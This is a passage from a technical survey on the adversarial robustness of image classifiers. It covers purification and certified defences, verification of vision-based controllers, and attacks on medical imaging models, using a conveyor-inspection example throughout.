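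An attacker can defeat MagNet without seeing its autoencoders. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017), the attackers trained 32 autoencoders of their own and looked for perturbations that defeated all of them at once. Those perturbations also defeated the defender's autoencoders 99% of the time on MNIST and every time on CIFAR-10. Getting past the defense raised the average Euclidean length of a perturbation only from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) got past MagNet without using any knowledge of it, by measuring perturbations by the sum of the absolute pixel changes instead of Euclidean length.

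Other repair methods use a generative adversarial network, or GAN, whose generator learns to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. Defense-GAN, which Shamir and colleagues list with MagNet among the defences based on off-distribution directions, uses a generator that turns a short list of random numbers into an image. For each input, the system adjusts those numbers by gradient descent, from several random starts, to make the generated image as close to the input as possible. It then classifies the generated image instead of the input, so the classifier only receives images that the generator can produce. An attacker can still look for an input whose closest generated image gets the wrong label.

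APE-GAN trains a network to turn adversarial images directly into normal-looking ones. Carlini and Wagner defeated it on every image by including the repair network in the gradient calculation. Their adversarial images had an average ℓ2 distance of 4.3 from the originals, and the repair network increased it to 5.8.

### Diffusion purification

Newer repair methods use diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators, which learn to turn noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time. In DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, repair has two stages. The system first mixes the image x with random noise z,

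$$x_{t} = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,z,$$

and then runs the diffusion model to remove the noise step by step. A smaller α drowns out more of the perturbation, but also more of the picture. *DiffAttack* (2023) reports that clean accuracy falls steadily as the noise increases, while robust accuracy is highest at a moderate level.

Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. This result was hard to check because PGD needs the gradient through the entire chain of denoising steps, and storing every step takes more memory than a graphics card has. Early tests therefore used approximations. BPDA, the method that defeated rounding defences, also works poorly against diffusion models because it assumes that the defence leaves an image almost unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that this assumption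 is roughly true of blurring and JPEG compression but not of diffusion models.

In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) solved the memory problem by saving only the image after each step and recomputing the rest when needed, which roughly doubles the running time. Robust accuracy was 41.76% with exact gradients, compared with 86.08% under BPDA. For a related method that repairs an image through 1,500 small random steps, it was 6.08% with exact gradients, compared with 54.90% under BPDA.

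Randomness is the other difficulty, because the same image can be labelled correctly after one run of DiffPure and wrongly after the next. An attacker who can submit an image repeatedly needs only one failure. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) therefore counted an attack as successful if any of ten purifications led to a wrong label, and separately tested a version of the defence that takes a majority vote.

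The table lists the CIFAR-10 scores, all at the same budget. Its re-evaluations include Lee and Kim's *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) and *ADBM* (2024). The attack from *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) has access to the random numbers the defence will use.

| Test of DiffPure | Attack and rule for success | Robust accuracy |
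|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Approximate gradients, one purification | 70.64% |
| *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* | PGD averaged over random draws | 46.84% |
| *ADBM* | Full gradients, more averaging and more steps | 45.83% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact gradients, 50 purifications combined | 42.75% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact gradients, majority vote of ten | 39.45% |
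| Kassis and colleagues | Exact gradients, any failure in ten | 17.19% |
| *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* | Random numbers known to the attacker | 16.8% |

Differences of a few points mean little, because the teams used different classifiers and only a few hundred test images. Still, roughly 40% accuracy is a fair estimate for a defender who combines many purifications. Adversarial training does better. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier that Tramèr used for comparison kept 59% accuracy at the larger budget of 10/255.

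Kassis and colleagues also dropped the ℓ∞ budget. Their low-frequency attack makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, which random noise doesn't easily drown out, and limits them by a measure of how different two images look to people. Against it, even with a majority vote over 128 purifications, DiffPure's accuracy was about 3% on CIFAR-10 and zero on ImageNet.

Later work has looked for more robust forms of repair. *TARO* (2026) treats repair as an optimisation problem guided by a diffusion model, and reports that it kept substantially more accuracy under the low-frequency attack than two standard diffusion purifiers, which both scored 0.0%. This result calls for caution because a similar method did much worse when retested. MimicDiffusion, which generates a new picture from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide, was reported to have 92.67% robust accuracy. Kassis and colleagues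 found that the original test had failed to compute the gradients through the guidance. When they corrected this, accuracy fell to 25.78% by majority vote, and to 2.73% if a single failed purification counted as a failure. *Keep It Real* (2025) adds that diffusion repair could require too much computation for a fast production line.

### What repair does to an image

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that purification moved adversarial images further from the originals. This contradicts the usual explanation for these methods, which is that they move an adversarial image back to the original. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 distance from the originals rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after it. Carlini and Wagner had found much the same with APE-GAN.

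Most of that movement is random. When Liu and Wei held the random numbers fixed, the diffusion model shrank a cloud of perturbed images around one photograph from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24, so diffusion models do remove much of a perturbation. Models that compressed the images more strongly kept more robustness when the randomness was fixed. The rest of the measured robustness came from randomness misdirecting the attack.

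The compression shrinks perturbations in off-distribution directions but largely preserves those along the distribution, because a model of natural images can't treat natural variation as an error. Repair could therefore protect against perturbations that exploit weights that training never changes, but not against an attack that makes one class look like another.

Kassis and colleagues point out that the denoising network also has exploitable errors. An attack that follows gradients through the network can steer each denoising step towards an image that the classifier will mislabel, so the repair step helps to produce the adversarial image.

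### Would a narrower domain help?

The model of normal images should be trained on the kind of images the classifier receives. When Du and colleagues protected a CIFAR-10 classifier with a diffusion model trained on food photographs, robust accuracy was 7.65%, compared with 35.48% for a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. Excluding other images from the training data brought no benefit in this test, since a diffusion model trained on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures reached 37.89%.

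Conveyor frames vary much less than CIFAR-10 images, and a rough calculation shows how much a tighter model of them could help. Suppose a detector predicts each frame and measures the ℓ2 distance between the prediction and the image, in brightness levels. The 480 belt values vary only between 198 and 202, so the normal distance over the belt is about 31. An attack that shifts every belt value by 8 raises it to about 178, which any reasonable threshold would catch. The other 2,592 values show the bracket. If the grain of the metal typically makes the prediction wrong by 20 levels per value, the normal distance there is about 1,018, and the same attack raises it only to about 1,097. Ordinary variation between brackets could easily hide that 8% increase.

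The detector is therefore strongest on the belt, where the software could instead overwrite the pixels and avoid false alarms. On the bracket, its strength depends on how well the model predicts the grain. A matt finish or more even lighting would help by making the metal more predictable. The fixed lamp might also help against low-frequency attacks, because gradual changes in shading are normal in holiday photographs but not in a closed housing.

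Restricting inputs to a narrow domain gives little protection if the clean-up step makes no use of that restriction. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested simple defences for AI agents that read web-shop pages, including JPEG compression and added noise, neither of which contains any model of what a shop page looks like. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about the defence and 8.3% against one who did. With added noise, the corresponding figures were 39.6% and 12.1%.

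In inspection, repairing images can hide real defects, a problem that does not arise when classifying photographs. Cracked brackets are rare, so a generative model trained on ordinary production learns that brackets have no cracks. It may then remove a genuine crack from the image, and the classifier will pass the part even without an attack. The operator could include many cracked brackets in the training images, but the model will then also accept cracks that an attacker has altered. Detection suits inspection better because the system should withhold a pass whether the frame is unusual or the bracket is defective. Neither method stops the supplier who sends genuine defective brackets, since every frame in that attack is what the camera normally records.

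## Can known limits on the images be used to prove robustness?

Stronger attacks lowered the scores of most detectors and repair methods, but no attack can overturn a certificate, because it is a proof. Pal and colleagues (2023) point out that almost all certified defences make no use of the structure of the data. The usual certificate covers a ball around the image, with the same radius in every direction, so in the conveyor example it covers the same size of change to the bare belt as to the bracket. A certificate that used the known limits could cover much larger changes in off-distribution directions.

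Randomized smoothing is the standard for comparison. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an image and returns the label that the network gives most often. If that label has probability p under the noise, no perturbation of ℓ2 length below σΦ⁻¹(p) can change the returned label, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

### Describing an image by training images

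Pal and colleagues assume that the images of each class lie near a flat subspace with few dimensions, an assumption that computer-vision researchers have long used to group photographs of faces under varying light. Their classifier stores the training images s₁, …, s_M and labels an input x as follows:

1. Write x as a weighted sum of training images plus an error e. Choose the weights c to minimise Σ|cᵢ| + (λ/2)‖e‖², which favours using few training images. The constant λ sets the cost of an error.
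2. Solve an equivalent problem, called the dual. Among all points d that satisfy |sᵢ · d| ≤ 1 for every training image, find the one closest to λx. The permitted points form a solid with flat faces, and each face belongs to a training image.
3. If λx is outside this solid, the closest point lies on one or more faces. Collect the training images that those faces belong to. The sum in step 1 uses only these images.
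4. Return the most common label among them.

Many inputs lead to the same faces and therefore get the same label. Pal and colleagues proved that this is true of every input x′ for which

$$\lambda x' = f + \sum_{i} \alpha_i t_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0,$$

where f is any point on the part of the surface found in step 3, and the tᵢ are the training images collected there (or their negatives). These inputs form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides that can be long in some directions and short in others.

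For example, suppose images have three pixels, the only training images are (1, 0, 0) for "pass" and (0, 1, 0) for "reject", and λ is 2. A point d is permitted if its first two values are between −1 and 1, and its third value can be anything. For the input x = (0.9, 0.1, 0), λx is (1.8, 0.2, 0), and the closest permitted point is (1, 0.2, 0), on the face of the "pass" image. The certificate covers every input whose first value is at least 0.5 and whose second is between −0.5 and 0.5. An attacker can leave this region by lowering the first value or raising the second by just over 0.4, but no change to the third pixel affects the label.

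The pixels that show the conveyor belt are like the third pixel if the software subtracts the average frame and sensor noise is negligible. This classifier provably ignores those pixels, whereas an ordinarily trained network keeps random weights for them.

The method assumes clean training images that lie exactly on the subspaces, whereas real images contain noise. The proof that the label stays constant holds for any training images, but it covers a smaller region when they are noisy. If the third pixel were 0.01 in the "pass" image and −0.01 in the "reject" image, the certificate would cover third values from about −40 to 60, which is still far wider than the range of a real pixel.

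### The comparison on MNIST

Pal and colleagues tested the method, using 10,000 stored training images, on MNIST digits resized to 32 × 32 pixels and scaled to an ℓ2 length of 1. They compared it with a convolutional network protected by randomized smoothing. At an ℓ2 budget of about 0.06, smoothing certified fewer than 10% of the digits, which is worse than guessing.

They then attacked the smoothed network with PGD, but after every step they moved the image back inside the polyhedron that their own method had certified. The smoothed network's accuracy fell below 10% at a budget of about 0.4. The subspace classifier remained about 97% accurate, because no change inside the polyhedron can affect its answer.

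The comparison shows that the polyhedron contains perturbations that defeat smoothing, but the 97% robust accuracy does not cover all perturbations of that length. An attacker who can leave the polyhedron may succeed, and the team found successful perturbations outside it with a black-box attack. The 0.06 figure also depends on how they ran smoothing. They estimated p from 100 noisy copies with 99.9% confidence, which limits the certified radius to about 1.5σ even if all the copies agree. With 10,000 copies, the limit would be about 3.2σ.

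The team could not efficiently compute the largest ℓ2 ball inside the polyhedron, because the calculation has one constraint for every corner of a face. Instead, they smoothed the subspace classifier, which gave it an ordinary ℓ2 certificate as well.

Each image took 11.7 seconds on one processor. Checking 50,000 brackets a day on a conveyor would take about seven processors, so the computation is manageable for small images. Colour photographs are harder to handle. For CIFAR-10, Pal and colleagues applied the method to features computed by another network, so the certificate covers changes to those features and not to pixels. They leave open whether a small change to the pixels could cause a large change in the features.

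### Projecting before smoothing

Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, found a simpler way to use the same kind of structure. Their system projects each image onto the leading principal components of the training data, then applies randomized smoothing to the result. If U is the matrix whose columns are those components and R is the radius that smoothing certifies, the label is the same for every perturbation δ with

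$$\|U^{\top}\delta\|_2 \le R.$$

This region is a cylinder with radius R in the directions that the projection keeps and no limit in the directions that it discards. The projection keeps 450 of the 3,072 directions for CIFAR-10 and 150 for SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs.

| Collection | Accuracy, ordinary smoothing | Accuracy, with projection | Median certified volume, ordinary smoothing | Median certified volume, with projection |
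|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.8% | 85.8% | 10^−4377 | 10^−3175 |
| SVHN | 92.6% | 91.4% | 10^−4280 | 10^−1578 |

The difference in volume looks enormous because the space has so many dimensions. Making the region about 2.5 times as wide in every direction on CIFAR-10, or about 7.6 times on SVHN, would produce the same increase. In the directions that the projection keeps, the certified radius was similar to that of ordinary smoothing. An attacker who uses those directions therefore needs a change of about the same size as before, which fits Carlini and Wagner's finding that projection did not make a convolutional network more robust to their attack.

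To test whether the discarded directions are a real weakness, Pfrommer and colleagues also attacked unprotected networks using only low-variance directions. On CIFAR-10, these were the directions outside the components that explain 99% of the variance. The attack succeeded about as often as ordinary PGD, but needed an ℓ∞ perturbation roughly four times as large. Random noise of the same size was much less effective. Projection therefore protects against a real weakness, though not the easiest one to exploit.

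Discarding low-variance directions is risky for inspection because the projection could erase a hairline crack. The certificate would still be valid, since it guarantees only that the label stays the same, whether or not the label is correct.

### Certificates for changes to a few pixels

The cylinder and the polyhedron don't directly limit an attacker who changes a few pixels by any amount, for example with a pen. Pal and colleagues (2024) designed a classifier, Box-NN, for this threat model. It stores a set of labelled boxes, each giving a permitted range for every pixel. The distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their ranges, and the image gets the label of the nearest box.

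The certificate is based on the image's distance to the nearest box, d₁, and its distance to the nearest box with a different label, d₂. Changing one pixel can increase d₁ by at most one and decrease d₂ by at most one, so the label can't change if the attacker alters fewer than (d₂ − d₁)/2 pixels. With distances of 3 and 30, for example, the image is safe against any change to up to 13 pixels.

Training starts with boxes that extend 0.1 above and below each pixel value of randomly chosen training images, then adjusts the boxes' edges by gradient descent. A count of pixels has no useful gradient, so the training program replaces it with the total amount by which values fall outside their ranges.

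On MNIST, Box-NN correctly classified and certified at least half of the test digits against changes to 13 pixels. Earlier methods did so for 8 to 12 pixels. Those methods either classify many copies of an image with most pixels blanked out, or divide the pixels into groups, classify each group separately, and combine the results by vote. On Fashion-MNIST, Box-NN reached 22 pixels and the earlier method tested reached 16. Some of the earlier methods certified more images than Box-NN against changes to very few pixels.

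Pal and colleagues report that the boxes are harder to train on more complex datasets. But boxes suit the conveyor belt, because its pixel values have a known range. If every box has the same range for the belt pixels, a change to the belt adds the same amount to the image's distance from every box, so it never affects the label.

Small defects remain a problem. If a cracked frame differs from a sound one in ten pixels, an image that takes five of those pixels from each is within five pixel changes of both. Again, the two frames cannot both be certified with their correct labels, here against five-pixel changes.

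### Verifying every image a camera can produce

All these certificates apply to one image at a time. When the scene is restricted enough to model, researchers can instead try to prove something about every image the camera could record.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, did this for a light aircraft taxiing along a runway in a flight simulator. A network reads images from a camera on the wing and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error, and a simple formula turns these into a steering angle. The proof has four stages:

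1. Train a GAN on 10,000 simulated images, so that its generator produces a runway image from four numbers. Two are the distance and the heading error, and the other two account for variation such as whether a centre-line dash is visible.
2. Connect the generator's output to the input of the controller. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixels, few enough for existing verification programs.
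3. Divide the possible distances and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, compute bounds on the steering angle over all the images that the generator can produce there.
4. Use the bounds to find every cell that the aircraft could reach next, and repeat.

The team proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position across its width if the heading error is reasonably small. They also proved that an aircraft starting on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The analysis was inconclusive for an aircraft near the edge and pointing outwards, which probably has too little time to turn.

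These networks were small. The generator had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and imitated a larger generator that the verification program could not handle. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, report that the original 200 × 360 colour images had been reduced to 8 × 16 greyscale images. The controller's last hidden layers had only eight neurons each.

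### Using camera geometry instead of a learned generator

A GAN can fail to produce images that the camera would record. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, avoided this by calculating the images from geometry. They studied an aircraft landing on a runway, which they represented as two parallel lines, 40 metres apart and 3,000 metres long. The aircraft's state is its pitch angle and three position coordinates. Each pixel is 1 if a runway line passes through it and 0 otherwise.

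Verification programs work best on networks of ReLUs, which can't represent perspective exactly because it involves division by distance. Santa Cruz and Shoukry therefore described the aircraft's position by where the ends of the runway lines appear in the image. In those coordinates, they could write the rest of the camera model as a ReLU network with weights set by hand. They connected this network to a landing controller trained by imitation, then used a verification program to check, region by region, whether the controller's commands stayed within a safe set.

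The camera model has no training error, but it covers only perfect black-and-white drawings of two lines. Real runway images also contain markings, shadows, grass and lens distortion.

In *Abstract Rendering*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) work with more realistic scenes, represented as clouds of coloured, partly transparent blobs called Gaussians, which software can fit to photographs. For a continuous range of camera positions and rotations, their program computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on each pixel's colour. It handled scenes with more than 750,000 Gaussians. An earlier method for scenes made of triangles was 2 to 14 times slower and did not allow rotation.

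This bounds the images, and a separate program must then verify the classifier on every image within the limits, including many that no camera position produces. At a sharp edge, moving the camera enough to shift the picture by one pixel can make a pixel's limits run from almost black to almost white, so an engineer would have to divide the permitted camera positions into very small ranges. Each Gaussian in the model also has the same colour from every angle, which suits a matt bracket better than a shiny one.

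### Larger images and an unsafe controller

The newest results concern a car that must brake before it reaches an obstacle. A network estimates the distance to the obstacle from a simulated camera image of 32 × 32 pixels, and a controller sets the brakes 20 times a second. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. They first searched each cell for a crash, then tried several proof methods on the cells where they found none.

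| Image generator | Verified by | GPU-hours | Cells proved safe | Cells with a failure | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey-scale GAN | Cai and colleagues | 374 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Grey-scale GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 1,043 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 550 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The colour results are incomplete because the team had not yet analysed 1,822 of the unresolved cells. In both versions, more than a third of the cells contain a starting state from which the simulated car fails. Some of these failures may involve speeds and distances at which no controller could stop in time. One failure is enough to mark a whole cell, so the car may be safe from other starting states in the same cell.

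The colour generator, which the team calls a world model, has only 29,000 parameters. Its extra inputs, unlike those of a GAN, represent physical conditions such as lighting, so an engineer can state which conditions the proof covers.

Verification still limits the choice of network. The original colour system estimated distance with an attention network of 1.73 million parameters. In about ten GPU-hours, the team could verify only 10 cells with that network, compared with 120 with a convolutional network of 98,000 parameters. But the larger network was more accurate, with an average error of 0.17 metres compared with 0.38 for the smaller one. Both are much smaller than ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters.

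### From the modelled images to the real camera

The complete proof for grey-scale images uses the less faithful generator. Its images scored 0.449 on structural similarity (1 means identical) against simulator frames not used in training, while the colour world model scored 0.823. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera it replaces. Their frames also came from a simulator, which itself differs from a real camera.

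Katz and colleagues measured the gap by finding, for each training image, the closest image that the generator could produce. This can reveal kinds of image that the generator never produces, such as those showing a centre-line dash. But they used the same images they had trained the generator on, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway. They leave other weather and times of day to future work.

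Proving robustness within some distance of every generated image could close the gap, if the distance were large enough to include the real frames. On the conveyor, this might fail because of the grain of the metal. If a model of the bracket is typically wrong by 20 levels per value, a real frame lies at an ℓ2 distance of about 4 from the model's prediction. The hairline crack changes the image by only 1.65, so a region large enough to cover the grain would contain images of both sound and cracked brackets. The generator would have to reproduce the grain so that a smaller distance would be enough.

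None of these proofs cover an attacker who alters pixels after the camera has recorded them. In the taxiing example, four numbers determine each 128-pixel image, so almost any edit to individual pixels produces an image the proof doesn't cover. Katz and colleagues cite an earlier study that found sequences of image noise that made a taxiing network steer off the runway. They propose combining the generator with noise perturbations, but allowing every pixel to change would give the verification program 128 more inputs. The proof also wouldn't cover a sticker on the runway unless the generator could produce images of it.

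For the conveyor, a proof over camera images could show whether a particular bracket gets the right label at every position and rotation the holder allows, because three numbers describe those movements. Possible cracks vary too much to be described by a short list of numbers, so the operator could prove this for sample cracks but not for all the defects a supplier might send.

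## Are models for standardised medical images harder to attack?

Hospitals restrict their images in much the same way that the holder, camera and lamp restrict those on the conveyor. Chest X-rays are in shades of grey, and radiographers position each patient so that the lungs appear in roughly the same place. A retinal photograph shows an orange disc with blood vessels branching from one bright spot. Very small perturbations still fool networks that classify these images, so restriction alone does not make a classifier robust.

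### How small a change was enough

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, attacked classifiers for three kinds of medical image. Each classifier was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on medical images with two labels. The attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, so they could change each pixel value by at most one brightness level.

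| Images | Task | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs | Find diabetic eye disease that needs referral | 91.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Chest X-rays | Find a collapsed lung | 94.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Skin photographs | Tell malignant from benign | 87.6% | 30.0% | 0.4% |

On the chest X-rays, PGD reduced accuracy to 0.6% with a budget of 0.3/255. An ordinary image file stores only whole brightness levels, so it can't record a change that small, but many medical formats store finer shades.

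Ma and colleagues conclude that medical images are much easier to attack than natural ones, which they say often require perturbations larger than 8/255. But they took that figure from earlier work on targeted attacks, while they used untargeted attacks, which are easier.

Untargeted attacks on natural images succeed with perturbations much smaller than 8/255. In the rounding tests of Chen and colleagues, one attack step of 1/255 reduced an ordinary ImageNet network's accuracy to 27.5%, close to the 30.0% for skin photographs under FGSM. Shamir and colleagues changed the labels of ImageNet photographs with perturbations of average ℓ2 length 0.15, while a budget of 1/255 allows lengths up to 1.5 at that image size. The retinal and chest networks may well be more fragile than ImageNet networks, but the difference is probably much smaller than eightfold.

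### Texture and network size

One of the two explanations Ma and colleagues offer is that medical images are full of fine biological texture. They mapped which pixels most affected the loss, and for some medical images these covered a much larger area than in ImageNet photographs, including tissue unrelated to the diagnosis. They consider this explanation only partial, since some natural images also have complex textures.

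The explanation the team considers more important is that ResNet-50 is too large for the task. Its internal representations of medical images were simple, and its loss rose far more steeply around a medical image than around a natural one. But we would expect a steep loss in any network that is easy to attack, so it doesn't identify network size as the cause. Testing that would have required training smaller networks on the same images, and the team used only ResNet-50.

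The small number of classes is unlikely to explain the fragility, because an attacker usually benefits from having more wrong labels available. When the team added a third and then a fourth diagnosis to the chest X-rays, accuracy under PGD at 0.3/255 fell from 0.56% to 0.30% and then 0.08%. However, the added diagnoses, masses and nodules, also made the task itself harder, lowering clean accuracy from 94.0% to 84.3%, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of classes.

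### Attacks that seemed easy to detect

Results for detectors on the same networks were more encouraging. Ma and colleagues measured detectors by AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of attacks caught against the share of normal images wrongly flagged. AUC equals the probability that the detector scores a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gets 100%.

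A simple detector that used activations from the network's second-to-last layer had an AUC above 98% against all four attacks on all three kinds of image. A detector based on kernel density, a method Carlini and Wagner had defeated on CIFAR-10 two years earlier, had an AUC above 99%. On natural images, such detectors often score below 80% against some of the same attacks. Ma and colleagues suggest that normal medical images activate only a small part of the network's internal representation, which makes a disturbance elsewhere easier to detect.

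None of those attacks tried to avoid detection. *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (Yao, He and colleagues, 2023) extends the group's 2020 paper, *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*. It tested attacks that also kept the network's internal features close to those of normal images. On retinal photographs, chest X-rays and brain scans, detectors that had scored near 100% mostly fell below 80%. Some fell far below 50%, meaning they rated the adversarial images as more normal than the real ones. The attacker didn't need to know which detector was in use.

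Yao and colleagues also explain why the original attacks were so easy to detect. In a network with two labels, the gradient always pushes the last layer's features in the same direction, given by the difference between the two labels' output weights. An attack that keeps following the gradient pushes the features far beyond those of any normal image. With more labels, this holds for only some of the features. The high detection scores may therefore be partly due to the two-label tasks, and not only to the standardised images.

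The features of medical images moved further than those of natural images under the same small perturbation budget. This made attacks that ignored the detector easier to spot, but gave attackers who tried to evade it more ways to avoid detection. Most detectors lost more of their AUC on chest X-rays than on CIFAR-10, even though the CIFAR-10 attacks had a budget at least eight times as large.

### Label sharpness

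A small tumour can change the correct label of a scan while leaving nearly all of it the same. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, tried to measure how close images with different labels can be. They define the label sharpness of a dataset as

$$\hat{K} = \max_{j,k} \frac{|y_j - y_k|}{\|x_j - x_k\|_2},$$

where x is an image, y is its label (0 or 1), and the maximum runs over all pairs among 1,000 sampled images. Pairs with the same label contribute zero, so label sharpness is simply 1 divided by the distance between the two closest images with different labels.

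The closest differently labelled images were typically about 4,000 apart in seven radiology datasets and 10,000 apart in four natural ones (ImageNet, CIFAR-10, SVHN and MNIST). These distances are calculated from their reciprocals, which were about 0.00025 and 0.0001. They are plausible only if pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, they are about 16 and 39.

Both distances are large compared with the 1.5 that a budget of 1/255 allows. Pal and colleagues' separation condition implies that a classifier that is robust on those sampled images must exist, so label sharpness at this level doesn't make the collapse at 1/255 unavoidable. But two sampled scans usually come from different patients, and much of the distance between them comes from differences in build rather than disease. The same scan with and without a small tumour could be far closer together, as with the hairline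 crack.

Konz and Mazurowski also derive a lower limit, proportional to 1/K̂, on the size of the perturbation needed to fool a network. They argue that a network trained on enough data becomes about as steep as the labels, and that a less steep network needs a larger perturbation. However, they prove this match in steepness only for pairs of unaltered images, medical or not. The proof doesn't cover directions that lead away from the data distribution, where training may leave the network much steeper than the data require.

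To test the prediction, they trained six network designs on two-class tasks from all eleven datasets, attacked them with FGSM and recorded how much the loss rose. The table gives the range across designs of the correlation between this rise and label sharpness.

| Datasets | Budget 1/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| All eleven | 0.47 to 0.77 | 0.18 to 0.58 |
| Seven radiology | 0.26 to 0.69 | −0.23 to 0.66 |
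| Four natural | −0.39 to −0.24 | −0.66 to −0.43 |

Across all the datasets, sharper labels went with greater vulnerability. Among the four natural datasets alone, sharper labels went with lower vulnerability for every design and budget. Four are too few to establish a reversal, but the overall correlation may largely reflect that the radiology datasets had sharper labels and were more vulnerable than the natural ones, whatever the reason.

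Poor clean performance could be one such reason. The networks trained on 9,250 images from CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, had test losses between 0.60 and 0.77. Always answering "50% likely" gives a loss of 0.69. The CIFAR-10 networks, trained on the same number of images, had losses between 0.08 and 0.18. Networks that can barely tell the classes apart may be easy to fool because many images lie near their decision boundaries.

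### Pretraining and what the attacker knows

Ma and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the network. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2020) studied an attacker who can't see or query the target network. This attacker trains a similar network, alters images to fool it, and then uses those images against the target. The changes were limited to about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255, which made them nearly invisible in retinal and tissue images and just visible in X-rays.

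The table gives the target network's AUC for diagnosis, which is the probability that it scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one. For chest X-rays, the AUC is an average over several findings. Some target networks started from ImageNet weights and others from random weights, and the attacker's network always started the same way as the target.

| Target's starting weights | Attacker's network | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph-node tissue |
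|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | No attack | 94% | 78% | 87% |
| ImageNet | Same design, same training images | 0% | 31% | 61% |
| ImageNet | Different design, same training images | 24% | 50% | 75% |
| Random | No attack | 86% | 75% | 87% |
| Random | Same design, same training images | 44% | 48% | 41% |
| Random | Same design, other training images | 56% | 56% | 67% |
| Random | Different design, other training images | 66% | 65% | 74% |

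Pretraining made networks for retinal and chest images much easier to attack in this way. The effect was strongest for retinal images, where pretraining had also improved diagnosis most. For tissue images, where pretraining had brought no improvement, networks with random starting weights were easier to attack than pretrained ones.

The cause seems to be similarity between the two networks rather than fragility added by pretraining. A pretrained retinal network kept an AUC of 80% under attack when the attacker's network had started from random weights, but 0% when the attacker's network was also pretrained. The leftover-weight mechanism may contribute. Further training should change the ImageNet weights little in directions where medical images don't vary, so two pretrained networks could share the same weaknesses there. Bortsova and colleagues didn't test this, and their results don't show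 whether pretraining helps an attacker who has full access.

They also question the claim that medical systems are easy to attack, because perturbations made without access to the target model tended to become visible before they were highly effective. Perturbations with the same budget ε are more noticeable in some kinds of image than in others, so it is hard to rank applications by ε alone.

Keeping the training images private helped, but not reliably. The team trained some target networks on a tenth of the images, none of which the attacker had. The performance of a pretrained retinal network still fell from 88% to 13% against an attacker using the same network design. One trained from random weights fell only from 61% to 60%, but it was hardly useful even before the attack. The conveyor operator has enough frames to train a useful network from random weights on private images. That would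 hinder an outsider, but not someone who obtains the network itself.

### Medical foundation models

Many newer systems build on a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images and then adapted to particular tasks. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked seven such models for microscope images of tissue. The images all had the same magnification and the same two dyes, and software had adjusted their colours to a common standard.

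The team computed a single pattern from 900 images and added it unchanged to images from other patients. The accuracy of the model used to design the pattern fell to 12%, about what guessing among the nine tissue types would give. The accuracy of another model, not used in the design, fell from 97% to 26%. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect. The perturbation budget was large, at 20/255. When the team fitted a separate perturbation to each image, accuracy fell from 97% to zero.

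Wang and colleagues' result shows that standardising colours does not prevent such a pattern. They did not compare against natural images, so the result doesn't show whether standardisation makes one easier to find. The colour adjustment came before the attack, so it constrained the data, not the attacker.

Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, attacked models that answer questions about medical images in words. Their attack changes regions of the image that don't matter for the diagnosis, drawing the model's attention away from the diseased area. It produced plausible but wrong diagnoses in six kinds of medical image, without access to the target model. Software could overwrite the empty margin of an X-ray, as it could the bare belt, but not healthy tissue, because a doctor or a network may need it for comparison.

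### How far restriction was really tested

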